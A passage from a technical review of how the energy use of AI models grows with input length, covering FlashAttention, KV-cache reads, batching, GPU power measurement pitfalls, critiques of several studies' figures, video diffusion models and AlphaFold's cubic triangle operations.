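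The inputs partly explain why these results are modest for a physical law. Zoubeirou a Mayaki used the product of batch size, sequence length, width and depth in place of a measured M, which leaves out the reading of parameters and the traffic between GPUs. In the better-fitting equation, doubling the FLOPs raises energy by only about 15%. That can't hold for large models, though it may describe small ones on poorly used GPUs. The paper's check on GPT-3 gives either 17 or 696 megawatt-hours, depending on how the GPUs share the work, while the reported figure is 1,287.

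The same approach works well with better counts. Karfakis and colleagues tracked the bytes moved at each level of memory and the operations wasted on padding, and took the energy per byte and per operation from published tests of the chip rather than fitting it to language models. Their predictions differed from measured energy by an average of 3.4% for inference on a single A100 and 4.4% for training. When they ignored the way GPUs split matrices into tiles, which causes data to be reread, their error for traffic from the shared cache rose from 3% to 48%.

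An energy estimate can also have a plausible total even when its parts are doubtful. Vartziotis and colleagues count six FLOPs per parameter for inference, but that is the rule for training, and a forward pass needs only a third as many. They then adjust the memory term to match published measurements. The total may therefore be about right, but the split between arithmetic and memory is unreliable.

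For the 100,000-token prompt, their figure of 0.52 picojoules per FLOP gives 2,100 joules for the arithmetic. This is a lower limit because it excludes idle power and all data movement within the chip. The gap between 2,100 and 5,700 joules gives a fair idea of how uncertain estimates made on paper are. Even in compute-bound work, data movement uses a noticeable share of the energy. Liu and colleagues traced 17.9% of the energy of one large matrix multiplication on an Nvidia B200 to transfers that ran alongside the arithmetic and added no clock cycles. By cutting those transfers, they wrote a program that needed 0.6% more cycles than Nvidia's best but used 5.6% less energy. It also finished about 5% sooner, because the chip could run at a higher clock speed within its power limit.

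### FlashAttention: the same operations, less energy

FlashAttention, which Tri Dao and colleagues published in 2022, is the standard example of how two programs can perform the same calculation with very different memory traffic. A simple attention program multiplies the queries by the keys and writes the n × n table of scores to main memory. It then reads the table back to turn the scores into weights, writes the weights out, and reads them again to average the values.

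At 100,000 tokens, the table for one head has ten billion entries, or five billion after the causal mask. Llama-3.1 8B has 1,024 heads across its layers. Writing and reading two masked tables per head, at two bytes per entry, would move about 41 trillion bytes. On an H200 that would take 8.5 seconds, and at 93 picojoules per byte it would use 3,800 joules, nearly three times the energy of the attention arithmetic.

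FlashAttention never writes the table to main memory. For each head it proceeds as follows:

1. It divides the queries, keys and values into blocks small enough for the fast memory beside the arithmetic units.
2. It loads one block of queries and one block of keys and values, and computes the scores between them.
3. It converts these scores into unnormalised weights by taking exponentials relative to the largest score so far, and adds them to a running total for each query.
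4. It multiplies the weights by the values and adds the result to a running output. If a later block contains a larger score, it rescales the earlier total and output to match.
5. After the last block, it divides each output by its total and writes only the result, one short list per token, to main memory.

The result is exact apart from rounding. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) gives the remaining traffic as proportional to n²h²/M, where h is the head size and M here is the capacity of the fast memory. The traffic still grows with the square of the length, but with a much smaller constant, and the storage needed grows only linearly. The program rereads keys and values for each block of queries, and this extra work on the chip offsets part of the saving. Recomputing the scores in training adds slightly to the FLOPs, but the program still uses less energy than the simple one.

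*Not All Attention Is Equal* reports that FlashAttention runs two to three times as fast as ordinary attention, and *Chopper* (2025) cites a 7.6-fold speed-up for attention alone. *Attentions Under the Microscope* (2025) compared several kinds of attention during training and found that FlashAttention used the least total GPU energy, mainly because the chip drew less power. A method that compares only tokens sorted into the same group by a hash function trained fastest but used the second-least energy. A design with a lower exponent can therefore use more energy than a well-written quadratic one, at least at the lengths compared.

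### Rereading the cache in decode

Decode never builds the table of attention scores that FlashAttention avoids storing, and its memory traffic grows with length because it rereads the KV cache. In Llama-3.1 8B, each token adds 131 kilobytes to the cache, because each of the 32 layers stores a key and a value of 128 numbers for each of eight key-value heads, at two bytes per number. At 1,800 tokens the cache holds 0.24 gigabytes, which is small compared with the 15 gigabytes of parameters. The two are equal at about 115,000 tokens. In full multi-head attention, where every query head has its own keys and values, the cache would be four times as large and would match the parameters at 29,000 tokens.

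In *Understanding the Energy Scaling of Large Language Model Inference Across Context Lengths*, Chkir, Danish and colleagues (2026) measured this effect on an A100. They ran four models for one user at a time, on contexts of 128 to 1,800 tokens, and recorded only the energy used to generate 200 new tokens.

| Model | Attention | Joules per new token, 128-token context | Joules per new token, 1,800-token context | Increase |
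|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | Full multi-head | 1.60 | 1.88 | 17.9% |
| Phi-3 Mini | Full multi-head | 3.70 | 4.33 | 17.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Shared keys and values | 2.33 | 2.42 | 3.6% |
| Mistral-7B | Shared keys and values, sliding window | 4.89 | 5.05 | 3.3% |

The type of attention determined how fast the energy rose, while the size of the model largely determined how high it was. Mistral-7B used about three times as much energy per token as OPT-1.3B at every length in the table, despite its more compact cache.

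These results fit the theory in direction, but their sizes need some caution. OPT-1.3B has 24 layers of width 2,048, so 1,672 more tokens of context add about 0.33 gigabytes to each read of its cache. At 105 picojoules per byte, that uses 0.035 joules, an eighth of the increase that Chkir and colleagues measured. Most of the rest probably comes from their software, a general-purpose library rather than an optimised server, which may copy the cache at each step. Reading OPT-1.3B's parameters should take less than 2 milliseconds on that chip, yet each token took about 11. The chip must have been idle much of the time, which also explains why longer contexts raised the energy without slowing generation.

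The increases of 3–4% are smaller than the differences between the team's experiments. In a separate test with the same 128-token context and one user, Gemma-2-2B used 3.67 joules per token instead of 2.33. Mistral-7B's sliding window, which limits attention to the most recent tokens, probably didn't contribute to its flat curve, because the window is 4,096 tokens, longer than any context in the test. Sharing keys and values is a more likely cause.

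All of these contexts are also short. A 1,800-token context is a few pages of text, and agents routinely work with 50 times as much. At that length, the cache makes up a large part of what the chip reads even in models that share keys and values, so the study can't show that these models' energy use stays flat.

### Batching, and how long contexts crowd it out

Batching saves a server most of the energy in decode because many users share each read of the parameters. Ma and colleagues found that going from one user to 32 cut the energy per token more than 20-fold for outputs of about 1,000 tokens. Chung and colleagues measured 46 models on production-grade software and report three- to fivefold reductions from larger batches.

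However, each user has a separate cache, so batching does not reduce the cache traffic per token. With b users at a context of s tokens, Llama-3.1 8B reads 15 gigabytes ÷ b, plus 131 kilobytes × s, for each token it generates. At 1,000 tokens, moving from one user to 32 cuts the bytes per token 25-fold. At 100,000 tokens, the same change would only halve them, and it would be impossible on a single H200 because 32 caches of 13 gigabytes need about three times the chip's 141 gigabytes of memory.

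The measurements show the same pattern on a smaller scale. Chkir and colleagues found that serving eight users instead of one cut OPT-1.3B's energy per token by 84% at 128 tokens of context, but by only 67% at 1,800. Ma and colleagues compared two versions of one model, one of which stores a compressed cache but needs some extra computation. With 32 users, the compressed version used less energy at outputs of 4,000 tokens or more. With one user, it used less only at the longest output they tested.

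Limited memory adds to the problem by forcing the server to use smaller batches. Chung and colleagues ran Qwen 3 32B on one B200, first for ordinary conversation and then for hard science questions that it answered with long chains of reasoning:

| | Conversation | Problem solving |
|---|---|---|
| Average output (tokens) | 627 | 7,035 |
| Largest batch | 512 | 128 |
| Joules per token at a batch of 128 | 0.209 | 0.312 |
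| Joules per token at the largest batch | 0.151 | 0.312 |
| Joules per response | 95 | 2,192 |

The answers were 11 times as long and used 23 times as much energy, or about twice as much per token. Longer caches raised the energy per token by half at equal batch size, and the smaller batch accounts for the rest of the increase. More memory can reverse the effect by allowing larger batches. GPT-OSS 120B ran on one H100 with a batch of at most 64, but two H100s allowed a batch of 2,048 and cut the lowest energy per token by 68%.

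### The 1/W law

In *The 1/W Law*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) express the effect of this crowding as a rule that tokens per watt halve whenever the context window doubles. They define tokens per watt as tokens per second per watt, which equals tokens per joule.

Let V be the memory left for caches, κ the cache size per token and W the context window. A server that reserves a full window for each user can hold n = V/(κW) users. In each step it reads the parameters and, if every window is full, all V bytes of cache, so the step takes the same time whatever the window size. Each step produces n tokens. Doubling W therefore halves both n and the tokens per second. If power stays constant, it also halves the tokens per joule.

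Chen and colleagues applied this to Llama-3.1 70B on a group of eight H100s:

| Context window | Users at once | Power per GPU (watts) | Tokens per watt (Chen and colleagues) | Exact halving from 4K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4K | 256 | 593 | 17.6 | 17.6 |
| 16K | 64 | 557 | 4.69 | 4.40 |
| 64K | 16 | 435 | 1.50 | 1.10 |
| 128K | 8 | 369 | 0.88 | 0.55 |

Chen and colleagues' figures depart from the law, which they write "is not approximate". When the context window grows 16-fold, from 4K to 64K, tokens per watt fall by a factor of only 11.7, because a GPU with fewer users draws less power.

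The absolute values also appear to be eight times too high, because the throughput is for the whole group of eight GPUs and the power is for only one. Dividing by eight gives 2.2 tokens per joule at 4K and 0.19 at 64K, or 0.45 and 5.3 joules per token. Without this correction, the 4K figure would be 0.06 joules per token, less than half of what Chung and colleagues measured for a model half the size on a newer chip. The correction doesn't change the ratios between windows.

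A more serious objection is that the law treats W as the longest context a server accepts, as if every request filled it. Common serving software such as vLLM allocates cache memory in small blocks as a text grows, so a 2,000-token request takes up the same space whether the limit is 4K or 64K. On such a server, energy depends on the actual length of the texts. Chen and colleagues estimate that sending short requests to separate servers with a small window would make a fleet about 2.5 times as efficient, but much of that gain probably disappears if the servers already allocate memory this way.

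They ran no hardware tests of the law, although their power curve for the H100 comes from published measurements. The Qwen results offer a rough check: outputs grew 11-fold, but energy per token only doubled, partly because prompts add to the context in both tasks and partly because reading the parameters still took a large share of each step. The law describes the limiting case where caches fill the memory and enough users are waiting to keep it full. A server with few requests runs small batches at any context length.

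The law also leaves out prefill, the processing of the prompt, which matters most for the long inputs the law is about. For Llama-3.1 8B serving one user, reading parameters and cache to generate a 500-token answer to the 100,000-token prompt takes about 1,300 joules. Prefill takes around 5,700 joules by the earlier estimate, and batching does little to reduce that because prefill is already compute-bound.

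## Measuring energy as inputs grow

The estimates so far have a wide margin of error. Measuring energy use can narrow it, but measurements are easily wrong because GPU power sensors miss short bursts of work and serving software may skip computation it has done before.

### The boundary and the sensor

The first choice in measuring energy is whether to cover the chip, the server or the whole facility. In *Small Talk, Big Impact*, Delavande, Pierrard and Luccioni (2026) ran Llama-3.1 8B on an H100 server. An average reply took 0.202 Wh on the GPU, 0.024 Wh on the main processor and an estimated 0.019 Wh in the server's memory. A GPU reading alone would have missed 18% of that total, which itself leaves out fans, power conversion and cooling. Metsch, Nafus and colleagues discuss the choice between on-device readings and a meter at the wall in *A Beginner's Guide to Power and Energy Measurement*.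 A wall meter captures everything in the server but can't show which part used the energy.

A GPU reading is usually enough to show how energy use grows with input length. *TokenPowerBench* (Niu, Zhang and colleagues) measured the energy use of GPUs and whole servers side by side and found that the rise with prompt length was nearly identical in both.

Nvidia's data-centre GPUs report a running total of energy, in millijoules, and the current power, which on recent chips is by default an average over the past second. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* uses the change in the running total over a run, because a one-second average blurs anything shorter. Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023), in *Part-time Power Measurements*, tested more than 70 GPUs and found that the sensors of the A100 and H100 measure power during only 25 of every 100 milliseconds.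 A 325-millisecond program on an A100 registered anywhere from 80 to 200 watts. When the team ran nine benchmark programs once each and used the reported power without correcting it, the energy differed from an external meter's measurement by 39% on average.

MUC.DAI, an AI research centre in Munich, found that the GPU's running energy total often returns out-of-date values at intervals below 100 milliseconds and behaves differently across platforms. The centre recommends adding up power readings instead, unless someone has validated the running total. Ma and colleagues used both methods on an H200, and the results agreed within 2% over decode runs. But both methods rely on the GPU's own electronics, so comparing them can't reveal a miscalibrated sensor. Detecting that error, which Yang and colleagues put at about 5%, requires an external meter.

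### Warm-up, run length and phases

Measurements should exclude the first runs after a model loads, which are often unrepresentative. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* discards ten by default. A hotter GPU uses more energy for the same computation, according to The ML.ENERGY Newsletter's *Engineering* (2026), so the lengths of the runs and of the pauses between them affect the result. Both should stay as constant as possible across input lengths. Otherwise, because long prompts heat the chip for longer, energy use may appear to grow faster with input length than it really does.

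Each measurement must last long enough for the counter to update. On the H200 it updates about ten times a second, and Ma and colleagues reported no run shorter than two seconds. By the earlier estimate, Llama-3.1 8B takes only about 0.03 seconds to process a 1,000-token prompt, so it could finish between two updates and seem to use no energy. About 70 such prompts in a row would fill two seconds. Yang and colleagues advise running a program 32 times or for at least five seconds, in four separate trials. On chips that sample only part of the time, they also insert short pauses so the sensor measures different parts of the work.

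Researchers can separate the energy of prefill from that of decode by comparing two kinds of run. A run limited to one output token gives the energy of processing the prompt, plus some set-up. Subtracting that from the energy of a run with a prompt of the same length and a full answer gives the energy of decode. Delavande and colleagues used this method with ten runs of each kind.

Dividing a request's total energy by the number of output tokens can hide the energy used to process the prompt. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* gives an example with Llama-3.2-1B and 16 simultaneous prompts of about 4,000 tokens each. When the answers grew from 10 to 512 tokens, energy per output token fell from 7.46 to 0.72 joules, while total energy rose from 1,190 to 5,930 joules. A straight line through the two totals gives about 1,100 joules for prompts and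 set-up, plus 0.6 joules for each output token. Energy per token fell only because longer answers spread those 1,100 joules over more tokens.

### Prompts the server has not seen

The prompt lengths should span orders of magnitude, for example from 1,000 to 256,000 tokens in fourfold steps, and several should exceed the crossover length. The answer has to be the same length for every prompt. Serving software can cap its length, and some programs can also stop the model from ending early.

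Prefix caching will spoil the measurement unless every prompt is new. A repeated prompt needs almost no computation after the first time, and a longer prompt that begins with an earlier, shorter one skips part of the computation. vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching* explains that vLLM finds matches by cutting each prompt into blocks and labeling every block with a hash, a short code computed from the block's tokens and everything before them. Random text at the very start of a prompt prevents matches because it changes every block's hash, while random text at the end would change only the last one.

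Prefix caching was off by default in the first version of vLLM, but the developers turned it on by default in the next version, V1. Ma and colleagues measured how much this can distort a result. With new random prompts and caching off, they measured the 13.9 millijoules per token given earlier. With repeated prompts and the default settings, attention-based models appeared to use less than 0.5 millijoules per token. The error also distorts comparisons with recurrent designs, because vLLM disables caching for them.

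An estimate of an agent's energy use should still include the savings from caching, calculated by applying a stated cache hit rate to the energy measured for uncached tokens.

The last steps are to repeat each combination of lengths and fit a curve with separate terms for the prompt and the answer.

### Prompts of up to 200,000 tokens

Krupp, Calatrava-Nicolas and colleagues (2026), in *The Real Cost of Context*, took most of these precautions at the input lengths agents now reach. They ran Mistral-Small-2603, which has 119 billion parameters and uses about 6 billion for each token. They served it with vLLM on three hardware setups (two H200s, four H200s and four H100s), in batches of 1 to 16 requests.

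The team tested 20 prompt lengths from 10,000 to 200,000 tokens, each with answers of 500, 1,000, 1,500 and 2,000 tokens, and repeated each of the 80 combinations 80 times. Every prompt began with a random number to prevent cache hits. The team calculated energy by adding up power readings from all the GPUs over the course of each prompt.

For two H200s serving one request at a time, the fitted energy in watt-hours is

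E = 0.0766 + 3.47×10⁻⁶·I + 9.97×10⁻¹¹·I² + 5.67×10⁻⁴·O + 8.59×10⁻⁹·I·O

where I is the number of input tokens and O the number of output tokens. The I and I² terms describe prefill, and the quadratic one matches the growth of attention. The O term is the basic cost of generating a token, and the I·O term is the extra cost of generating it after a long prompt. Krupp and colleagues also tried terms in O² and I²·O but dropped them as statistically insignificant. The equation explains 99.5% of the variation in energy.

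For a 500-token answer, it gives the following energy in watt-hours:

| Term | 10,000 input tokens | 100,000 input tokens | 200,000 input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.077 | 0.077 | 0.077 |
| Input, linear | 0.035 | 0.347 | 0.694 |
| Input, quadratic | 0.010 | 0.997 | 3.988 |
| Output | 0.284 | 0.284 | 0.284 |
| Input × output | 0.043 | 0.430 | 0.859 |
| Total | 0.45 | 2.13 | 5.90 |

The quadratic term passes the linear one near 35,000 tokens and makes up 68% of the total at 200,000. The energy of the whole request rises only 4.8-fold as the prompt grows tenfold from 10,000 to 100,000 tokens, because the answer and the fixed overhead account for most of the energy when prompts are short. It then rises 2.8-fold as the prompt doubles to 200,000 tokens. Someone who measured only the first range could report sublinear growth even though the model's attention is quadratic.

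Long prompts also increase the energy needed to generate the answer. With 66,000 tokens of input, each new token takes twice as much energy as it would after a very short prompt, and with 200,000 it takes four times as much. Solovyeva and Castor (2026), in *Towards Green AI*, saw the same effect in ten smaller models with inputs of up to 8,000 tokens. Higher energy use during prefill raised the energy per generated token by 1.3% to 51.8%, depending on the model.

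At 100,000 tokens, the total of 2.13 Wh is about 7,700 joules. The previous section's paper estimate for Llama-3.1 8B was about 7,000 joules for the same prompt and answer lengths. The models and the number of chips differ, so the match is partly luck, but it suggests that the paper method gives the right order of magnitude.

The individual coefficients are less reliable than the totals. Krupp and colleagues also fitted an equation of the same form to the running time, so dividing a term's energy by its time gives its average power. This is about 260 watts per chip for the output term, which is typical of decode, and 680 watts for the quadratic term, just under the H200's 700-watt rating. But for the linear term it is about 850 watts, which the chip shouldn't be able to sustain. The fit has probably assigned some energy or time to the wrong term, and if so the true crossover is noticeably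 higher or lower than 35,000 tokens.

The equation covers GPU energy for one model and one request at a time. On a busy server, batching would cut the energy used to generate the answer much more than the energy used to process the prompt, so the prompt's share would probably be larger than in the table.

### Why earlier studies found that inputs hardly matter

Several earlier studies concluded that the length of the response determines nearly all of the energy used. *The Price of Prompting* (2024) predicted energy use almost perfectly (R² = 0.996) from response length, model type and hardware, without using the prompt. In December 2025, Wang and colleagues still described prefill's contribution as negligible.

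Most of these studies used short prompts. Krupp and colleagues list the input lengths in earlier work, and many stop at or before about 4,000 tokens. One study used 8 tokens, another 100 to 400, and another 64 to 4,096. The data behind EcoLogits, a tool for estimating the footprint of AI requests, include a prompt of about 55,000 tokens, but the median prompt has 44. EcoLogits also leaves input tokens out of its estimate of GPU energy, so it would give the same figure for a 500-token answer whether the prompt had 10,000 tokens or 200,000.

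If the fitted equation also holds below 10,000 tokens, lengthening a prompt from 100 to 4,000 tokens raises the energy of a request with a 500-token answer by only 9%, and the quadratic term accounts for 0.4% of the total. A study of short prompts could easily miss such changes if its sensor had an error of 5%.

Delavande and colleagues found that prefill energy rose linearly with input length in their 10,000 chat conversations. They also fitted a formula to prefill time, with a linear term and a quadratic term. The quadratic term accounts for only 13% of the time at 4,000 tokens and doesn't equal the linear term until about 27,000 tokens. The straight line therefore describes ordinary chats fairly well, but extending it to an agent's longer prompts would underestimate their energy use.

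A large effect can appear at shorter input lengths if the answer is short or researchers divide energy use by the number of output tokens. In Niu and colleagues' tests, increasing the input from 2,000 to 10,000 tokens roughly tripled the energy per token of Llama 3 70B.

### A result that fails an arithmetic check

In *The Cost of Context*, Ruf and Detyniecki (2026) concluded that, even for prompts of more than 100,000 tokens, input tokens remain "effectively negligible" compared with output tokens in well-optimised software. They ran Llama-3.1 8B and Qwen-2 7B on an A100 with two programs, vLLM and Hugging Face's Transformers library, and limited the output to one token to isolate prefill. They report that the Llama model processed 112,000 tokens in 3.54 seconds with vLLM and 25.54 seconds with Transformers.

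A FLOP count shows whether these times are possible. Processing 112,000 tokens with Llama-3.1 8B requires 4.9 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs by the formula used earlier. The A100's peak rate is 312 trillion FLOPs per second, so the processing takes at least 15 seconds.

| | vLLM | Transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Reported time (seconds) | 3.54 | 25.54 |
| Implied share of peak rate | 440% | 61% |
| Reported energy (joules) | 1,005 | 7,600 |
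| Arithmetic alone, at 0.70 picojoules per FLOP (joules) | 3,400 | 3,400 |

The Transformers result is plausible on both counts, but the vLLM result is not. Even if attention took no time, the multiplications with the parameters would take 5.0 seconds at the peak rate. Either the prompt was shorter than intended or vLLM skipped most of the work.

Prefix caching is the likely cause. Ruf and Detyniecki made their prompts by repeating one base text and cutting it to length, so each longer prompt probably began with the whole of the shorter ones. They also ran a warm-up pass before each measurement. Attention performs the same operations whatever the words are, so they argue that repeated text can't affect the result, but whether cached work can be reused does depend on the words. The Transformers library doesn't normally keep a cache from one request to the next, which would explain why only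 the vLLM figure is impossible.

The paper doesn't state whether caching was on, so this explanation is unproven, and the numbers don't fit it perfectly. A complete cache hit should have used far less energy than the 9 millijoules per token in the vLLM result. If the cache had held only the 65,536-token prompt from the previous step of the sweep, the remaining work would still have taken nine seconds at the peak rate. The reported time would fit if about nine-tenths of the prompt came from the cache and the rest was processed at the speed of the Transformers run. Repeating the test with new prompts and caching off would show whether caching explains the result.

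Even if the figures are accurate, the energy used by long prompts isn't negligible. Ruf and Detyniecki found that, at 112,000 tokens, one output token took about 750 times as much energy as one input token in vLLM. The whole prompt therefore uses about as much energy as 150 output tokens, or 23% of the total for a request with a 500-token answer. The equation in *The Real Cost of Context* gives a higher figure, equivalent to about 1,070 output tokens, for a prompt of that length.

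Studies also disagree on whether vLLM or Transformers uses less energy. Ruf and Detyniecki report that vLLM used 7.6 times less energy than Transformers for the long Llama prompt. Niu and colleagues, who used prompts of up to 10,000 tokens on H100s, found that vLLM used about three times more energy than Transformers in prefill.

### Estimating a closed model from its response time

Companies that sell access to closed models rarely disclose the hardware behind them, so outsiders can measure only how long a response takes. Krupp, Banwari and colleagues (2026), in *This Is Taking Too Long*, proposed multiplying that time by the power that a local copy of the same model draws:

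energy of the remote request ≈ local power × remote response time

They tried this with two Mistral models that anyone can download or use through the company's paid service. The paid service's time per token was closer to that of their H100s and H200s than to that of their A100s. They took one version of the H100 as representative and estimated that 100 prompts to the smaller model used about 100 Wh.

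That estimate depends on a local measurement, and it is unclear what the measurement covers. The H100 version they chose is rated at 400 watts, but the reported energy and running time imply an average of 585 watts. The reported energy therefore probably includes something besides the GPU, or some correction for it.

In their later study of Mistral-Small-2603, Krupp and colleagues refined the method. They sent prompts of 10,000 to 200,000 tokens to Mistral's own service, subtracted the network delay, and fitted a curve to the response times. They then found which of 15 local set-ups had the most similar curve and used its energy equation for the remote service. The closest match was the pair of H200s serving one request at a time, which gave the equation above.

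The two curves match only loosely. They typically differ by 1.9 seconds, and their similar totals are made up of different parts. After a short prompt, the remote service took 70% longer than the local machine to generate each token, but as prompts grew, its time per token rose only about a third as fast. A commercial service also almost certainly handles many requests at once, unlike the local set-up. With more chips and a larger batch, it could have the same response time and use much less energy per request. According to *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (2025), small test set-ups tend to overestimate the energy use of large, busy ones for this reason.

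Estimating energy use from response time can produce large errors. Suppose a response takes ten seconds on chips that draw 700 watts each. If one chip serves 32 users at once, each user's share is about 220 joules. If eight chips serve one user, the response uses 56,000 joules, or 256 times as much, in the same amount of time. Time spent waiting in a queue would add further uncertainty.

Published figures for closed models therefore depend heavily on assumptions about the hardware. *How Hungry is AI?* (2025) estimated that a request with about 7,000 words of input and 1,000 of output used 39.2 Wh with OpenAI's o3 and 0.45 Wh with GPT-4.1 nano. It also estimated that GPT-4o mini used slightly more energy than the much larger GPT-4o, because it assumed the smaller model ran on older A100 chips. Krupp, Banwari and colleagues criticise these time-based estimates because no measurements support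 them.

Response times are more useful for finding the shape of the curve. The quadratic coefficient for Mistral's service, 2.70 × 10⁻⁷ milliseconds per squared token, is within 2% of the coefficient measured on the two local H200s. An outsider can therefore detect quadratic growth in a closed model by sending it increasingly long new prompts. Converting the seconds to joules, however, requires the number of chips, their power and the batch size, which the provider would have to disclose.

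## Video generation, protein structure and three-way attention

In the language models discussed so far, the quadratic part of the computation matters only for prompts of tens of thousands of tokens, and most people send much shorter ones. In a video generator, it starts to matter at less than a second of footage. Some protein models contain cubic steps that account for most of the computation once a protein is fairly large. Three-way attention compares tokens in threes instead of pairs, and its cubic step would dominate after a few hundred tokens if designers didn't restrict it.

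### How many tokens a video contains

Most text-to-video models are diffusion models. They start from random noise and remove a little of it at each of several dozen denoising steps, until a video remains. Delavande, Pierrard and Luccioni (2025), in *Video Killed the Energy Budget*, analysed one of them in detail, the 1.3-billion-parameter version of the open model WAN2.1. It works on a compressed form of the video in which each token stands for a patch of 16 × 16 pixels over four frames. A clip of T frames, each H pixels high and W wide, therefore has about

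ℓ = (1 + T/4) × (H/16) × (W/16)

tokens. A five-second clip with 81 frames of 720 × 1,280 pixels has 21.25 × 45 × 80 = 76,500.

At each denoising step, the transformer processes all of these tokens at once, much as a language model does in prefill. Without a causal mask, attention takes the full 4ℓ²d FLOPs per layer, where d is the model's width. WAN2.1 runs the transformer twice per step, once with the user's prompt and once without it, to strengthen the prompt's influence. Fifty steps therefore take 100 passes. The tokens change at every step, so the model can't reuse earlier results exactly, whereas a language model can with its KV cache.

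The rest of a layer takes about 28ℓd² + 4ℓmd FLOPs, where m is the number of prompt tokens, which WAN2.1 always pads or cuts to 512. This equals the quadratic term, 4ℓ²d, at a crossover length of 7d + m, or 14,848 tokens for the width of 2,048 that Delavande and colleagues list. At 720 × 1,280 pixels, the clip reaches that length after about 12 frames. In the full five-second clip, the quadratic term makes up 84% of the transformer's FLOPs.

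Doubling both the height and width of a video quadruples the number of tokens, which multiplies the attention computation by 16. Total computation grows less than that because the rest only quadruples. Going from 360 × 640 to 720 × 1,280 pixels takes about 11 times as many FLOPs, and going from 720 × 1,280 to 1,440 × 2,560 would take 14 times as many. Doubling the number of frames nearly doubles the tokens and nearly quadruples the attention computation, so one ten-second clip needs almost twice as much attention computation as two five-second clips.

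### A test of the paper estimate

The earlier formula for converting FLOPs to energy suits video generation, because the chip spends nearly all its time on large matrix multiplications. The transformer uses 1.83 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs to generate the five-second clip. Delavande and colleagues found a utilisation of 0.456 on an H100, whose peak rate is 989 trillion FLOP/s. With these values, the formula gives 406 seconds and, at 700 watts, 79 Wh. They measured 410 seconds and 78.8 Wh on the GPU.

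The researchers obtained the 0.456 by fitting the formula to their own measurements, so a match at one setting is weak evidence for the formula. The stronger evidence is that the same value worked across a wide range of settings. They varied the picture size from 256 × 256 to 3,520 × 1,980 pixels, the clip length from 4 to 100 frames and the number of denoising steps from 1 to 200, running each setting five times after two warm-up runs. Energy grew roughly with the square of the token count and in direct proportion to the number of steps. The predictions were off by an average of 11.6% when they varied the picture size, 6.6% when they varied the number of frames and 1.9% when they varied the number of steps. By the same formula, generating five seconds of video at the largest picture size would keep the chip busy for five and a half hours and use 3.9 kWh.

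The fitted utilisation of 0.456 is probably too high. The paper's dimensions, 32 layers of width 2,048, would give about 2.1 billion parameters, but the model has 1.3 billion. If the real model is smaller than those dimensions imply, it performs fewer FLOPs than were counted in the same 410 seconds. This barely affects the energy predictions, because the fitted utilisation compensates for the error, but using 0.456 for a different model would probably underestimate its energy use.

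### Energy per clip

Delavande and colleagues also ran seven open models at their default settings on the same H100 and added up the energy of the GPU, the main processor and the memory:

| Model | Denoising steps | Picture size | Frames | Energy per clip (Wh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AnimateDiff | 4 | 512 × 512 | 16 | 0.14 |
| LTX-Video | 40 | 512 × 704 | 121 | 3.7 |
| CogVideoX-2B | 50 | 480 × 720 | 49 | 9.7 |
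| CogVideoX-5B | 50 | 480 × 720 | 49 | 25 |
| Mochi-1 | 64 | 480 × 848 | 84 | 52 |
| WAN2.1 1.3B | 50 | 720 × 1,280 | 81 | 90 |
| WAN2.1 14B | 50 | 720 × 1,280 | 81 | 415 |

The highest figure is about 3,000 times the lowest, but the clips differ too much in length and sharpness for the table to be used to rank the models by efficiency. The two WAN2.1 models are easier to compare because they make clips of the same size. The larger one has about 11 times as many parameters but uses only 4.6 times as much energy. Most of the computation is attention, which grows more slowly with a model's width than the number of parameters does.

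The LTX-Video figures can't all be right. They have the GPU using 3.16 Wh in 9.7 seconds, which would average about 1,170 watts on a chip with a 700-watt limit. The processor and memory figures also imply nearly twice the power they do for the other models, so the energy measurement probably covers nearly twice the stated time.

Measurements on newer hardware and better software fall in the same range. Chung and colleagues measured 26 kilojoules to 1.16 megajoules (7 to 322 Wh) of GPU energy per video on Nvidia's B200. Resolution and video length often affected energy use more than model size did. CogVideoX 1.5, with 5 billion parameters, used more energy than the 14-billion-parameter WAN2.1 because its default resolution is 768 × 1,360 pixels and WAN2.1's was 480 × 832. HunyuanVideo, which is about the same size as WAN2.1, used four times as much energy while generating 129 frames at a higher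 resolution. When the B200 and the H100 had to run at the same speed, the B200's median energy saving for video was only 4%.

Developers can lower the constant factor substantially. Delavande and colleagues cite savings of up to 1.62-fold from reusing similar intermediate results between denoising steps, and halving the number of steps roughly halves the energy. *Accelerating Video Diffusion via Training-Free Trajectory Routing* (2026) describes TRACK, a method that avoids running the large model at every step. On an A100, TRACK cut the denoising energy of Nvidia's Cosmos 3 by nearly 60%, or 35 Wh per video, which implies a drop from about 60 Wh to 24 Wh. Batching saves a lot of energy in language models but almost none in video generation, because even a single video keeps the chip's arithmetic units busy.

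Commercial services disclose very little, so figures for them are estimates. In *Measured from the feed*, Coignion, Bugeau and colleagues (2026) started from the WAN2.1 formula and multiplied it by 0.279 to match a reported figure for a commercial model, Seedance 1.5. With the mix of clip lengths and picture sizes they saw on OpenAI's Sora, this gives an average of 24.4 Wh of GPU energy per video in 2026. In their main scenario for 2030, longer and sharper clips alone would raise that figure 20.9-fold, but better chips and software would limit the increase to 8.8-fold, or 214 Wh. The scenario assumes both the growth in quality and the pace of optimisation, about 10% a year. Still, the calculation shows how quadratic growth can outpace steady efficiency gains when users keep asking for larger outputs.

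### Why protein models work on triangles

A protein is a chain of amino acids, called residues once they are in the chain, that folds into a particular shape. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) introduced AlphaFold 2, a model that predicts the shape from the sequence of residues. For a protein with L residues, the model keeps a table of L × L entries, one for each pair. Each entry is a list of numbers describing how the two residues relate.

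The entries have to agree with one another. If residue A is close to B and B is close to C, then A can't be far from C. AlphaFold therefore updates the entry for each pair by looking at every possible third residue and the triangle that the three form. It does this in two ways:

- Triangle attention treats each row of the table as a sequence and runs attention along it. To update the pair (i, j), it compares that entry with the entry (i, k) for every k, adjusts each score using (j, k), the third side of the triangle, and takes a weighted average.
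- Triangle multiplication multiplies the entries (i, k) and (j, k) together and adds up the products over every k, without computing attention weights.

Each of the L² pairs forms a triangle with each of L possible third residues, so both operations take a number of steps proportional to L³. A 384-residue protein has 147,456 pairs and 57 million triangles, while a 2,500-residue protein has 6.25 million pairs and 15.6 billion triangles.

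### The effective exponent of AlphaFold 2

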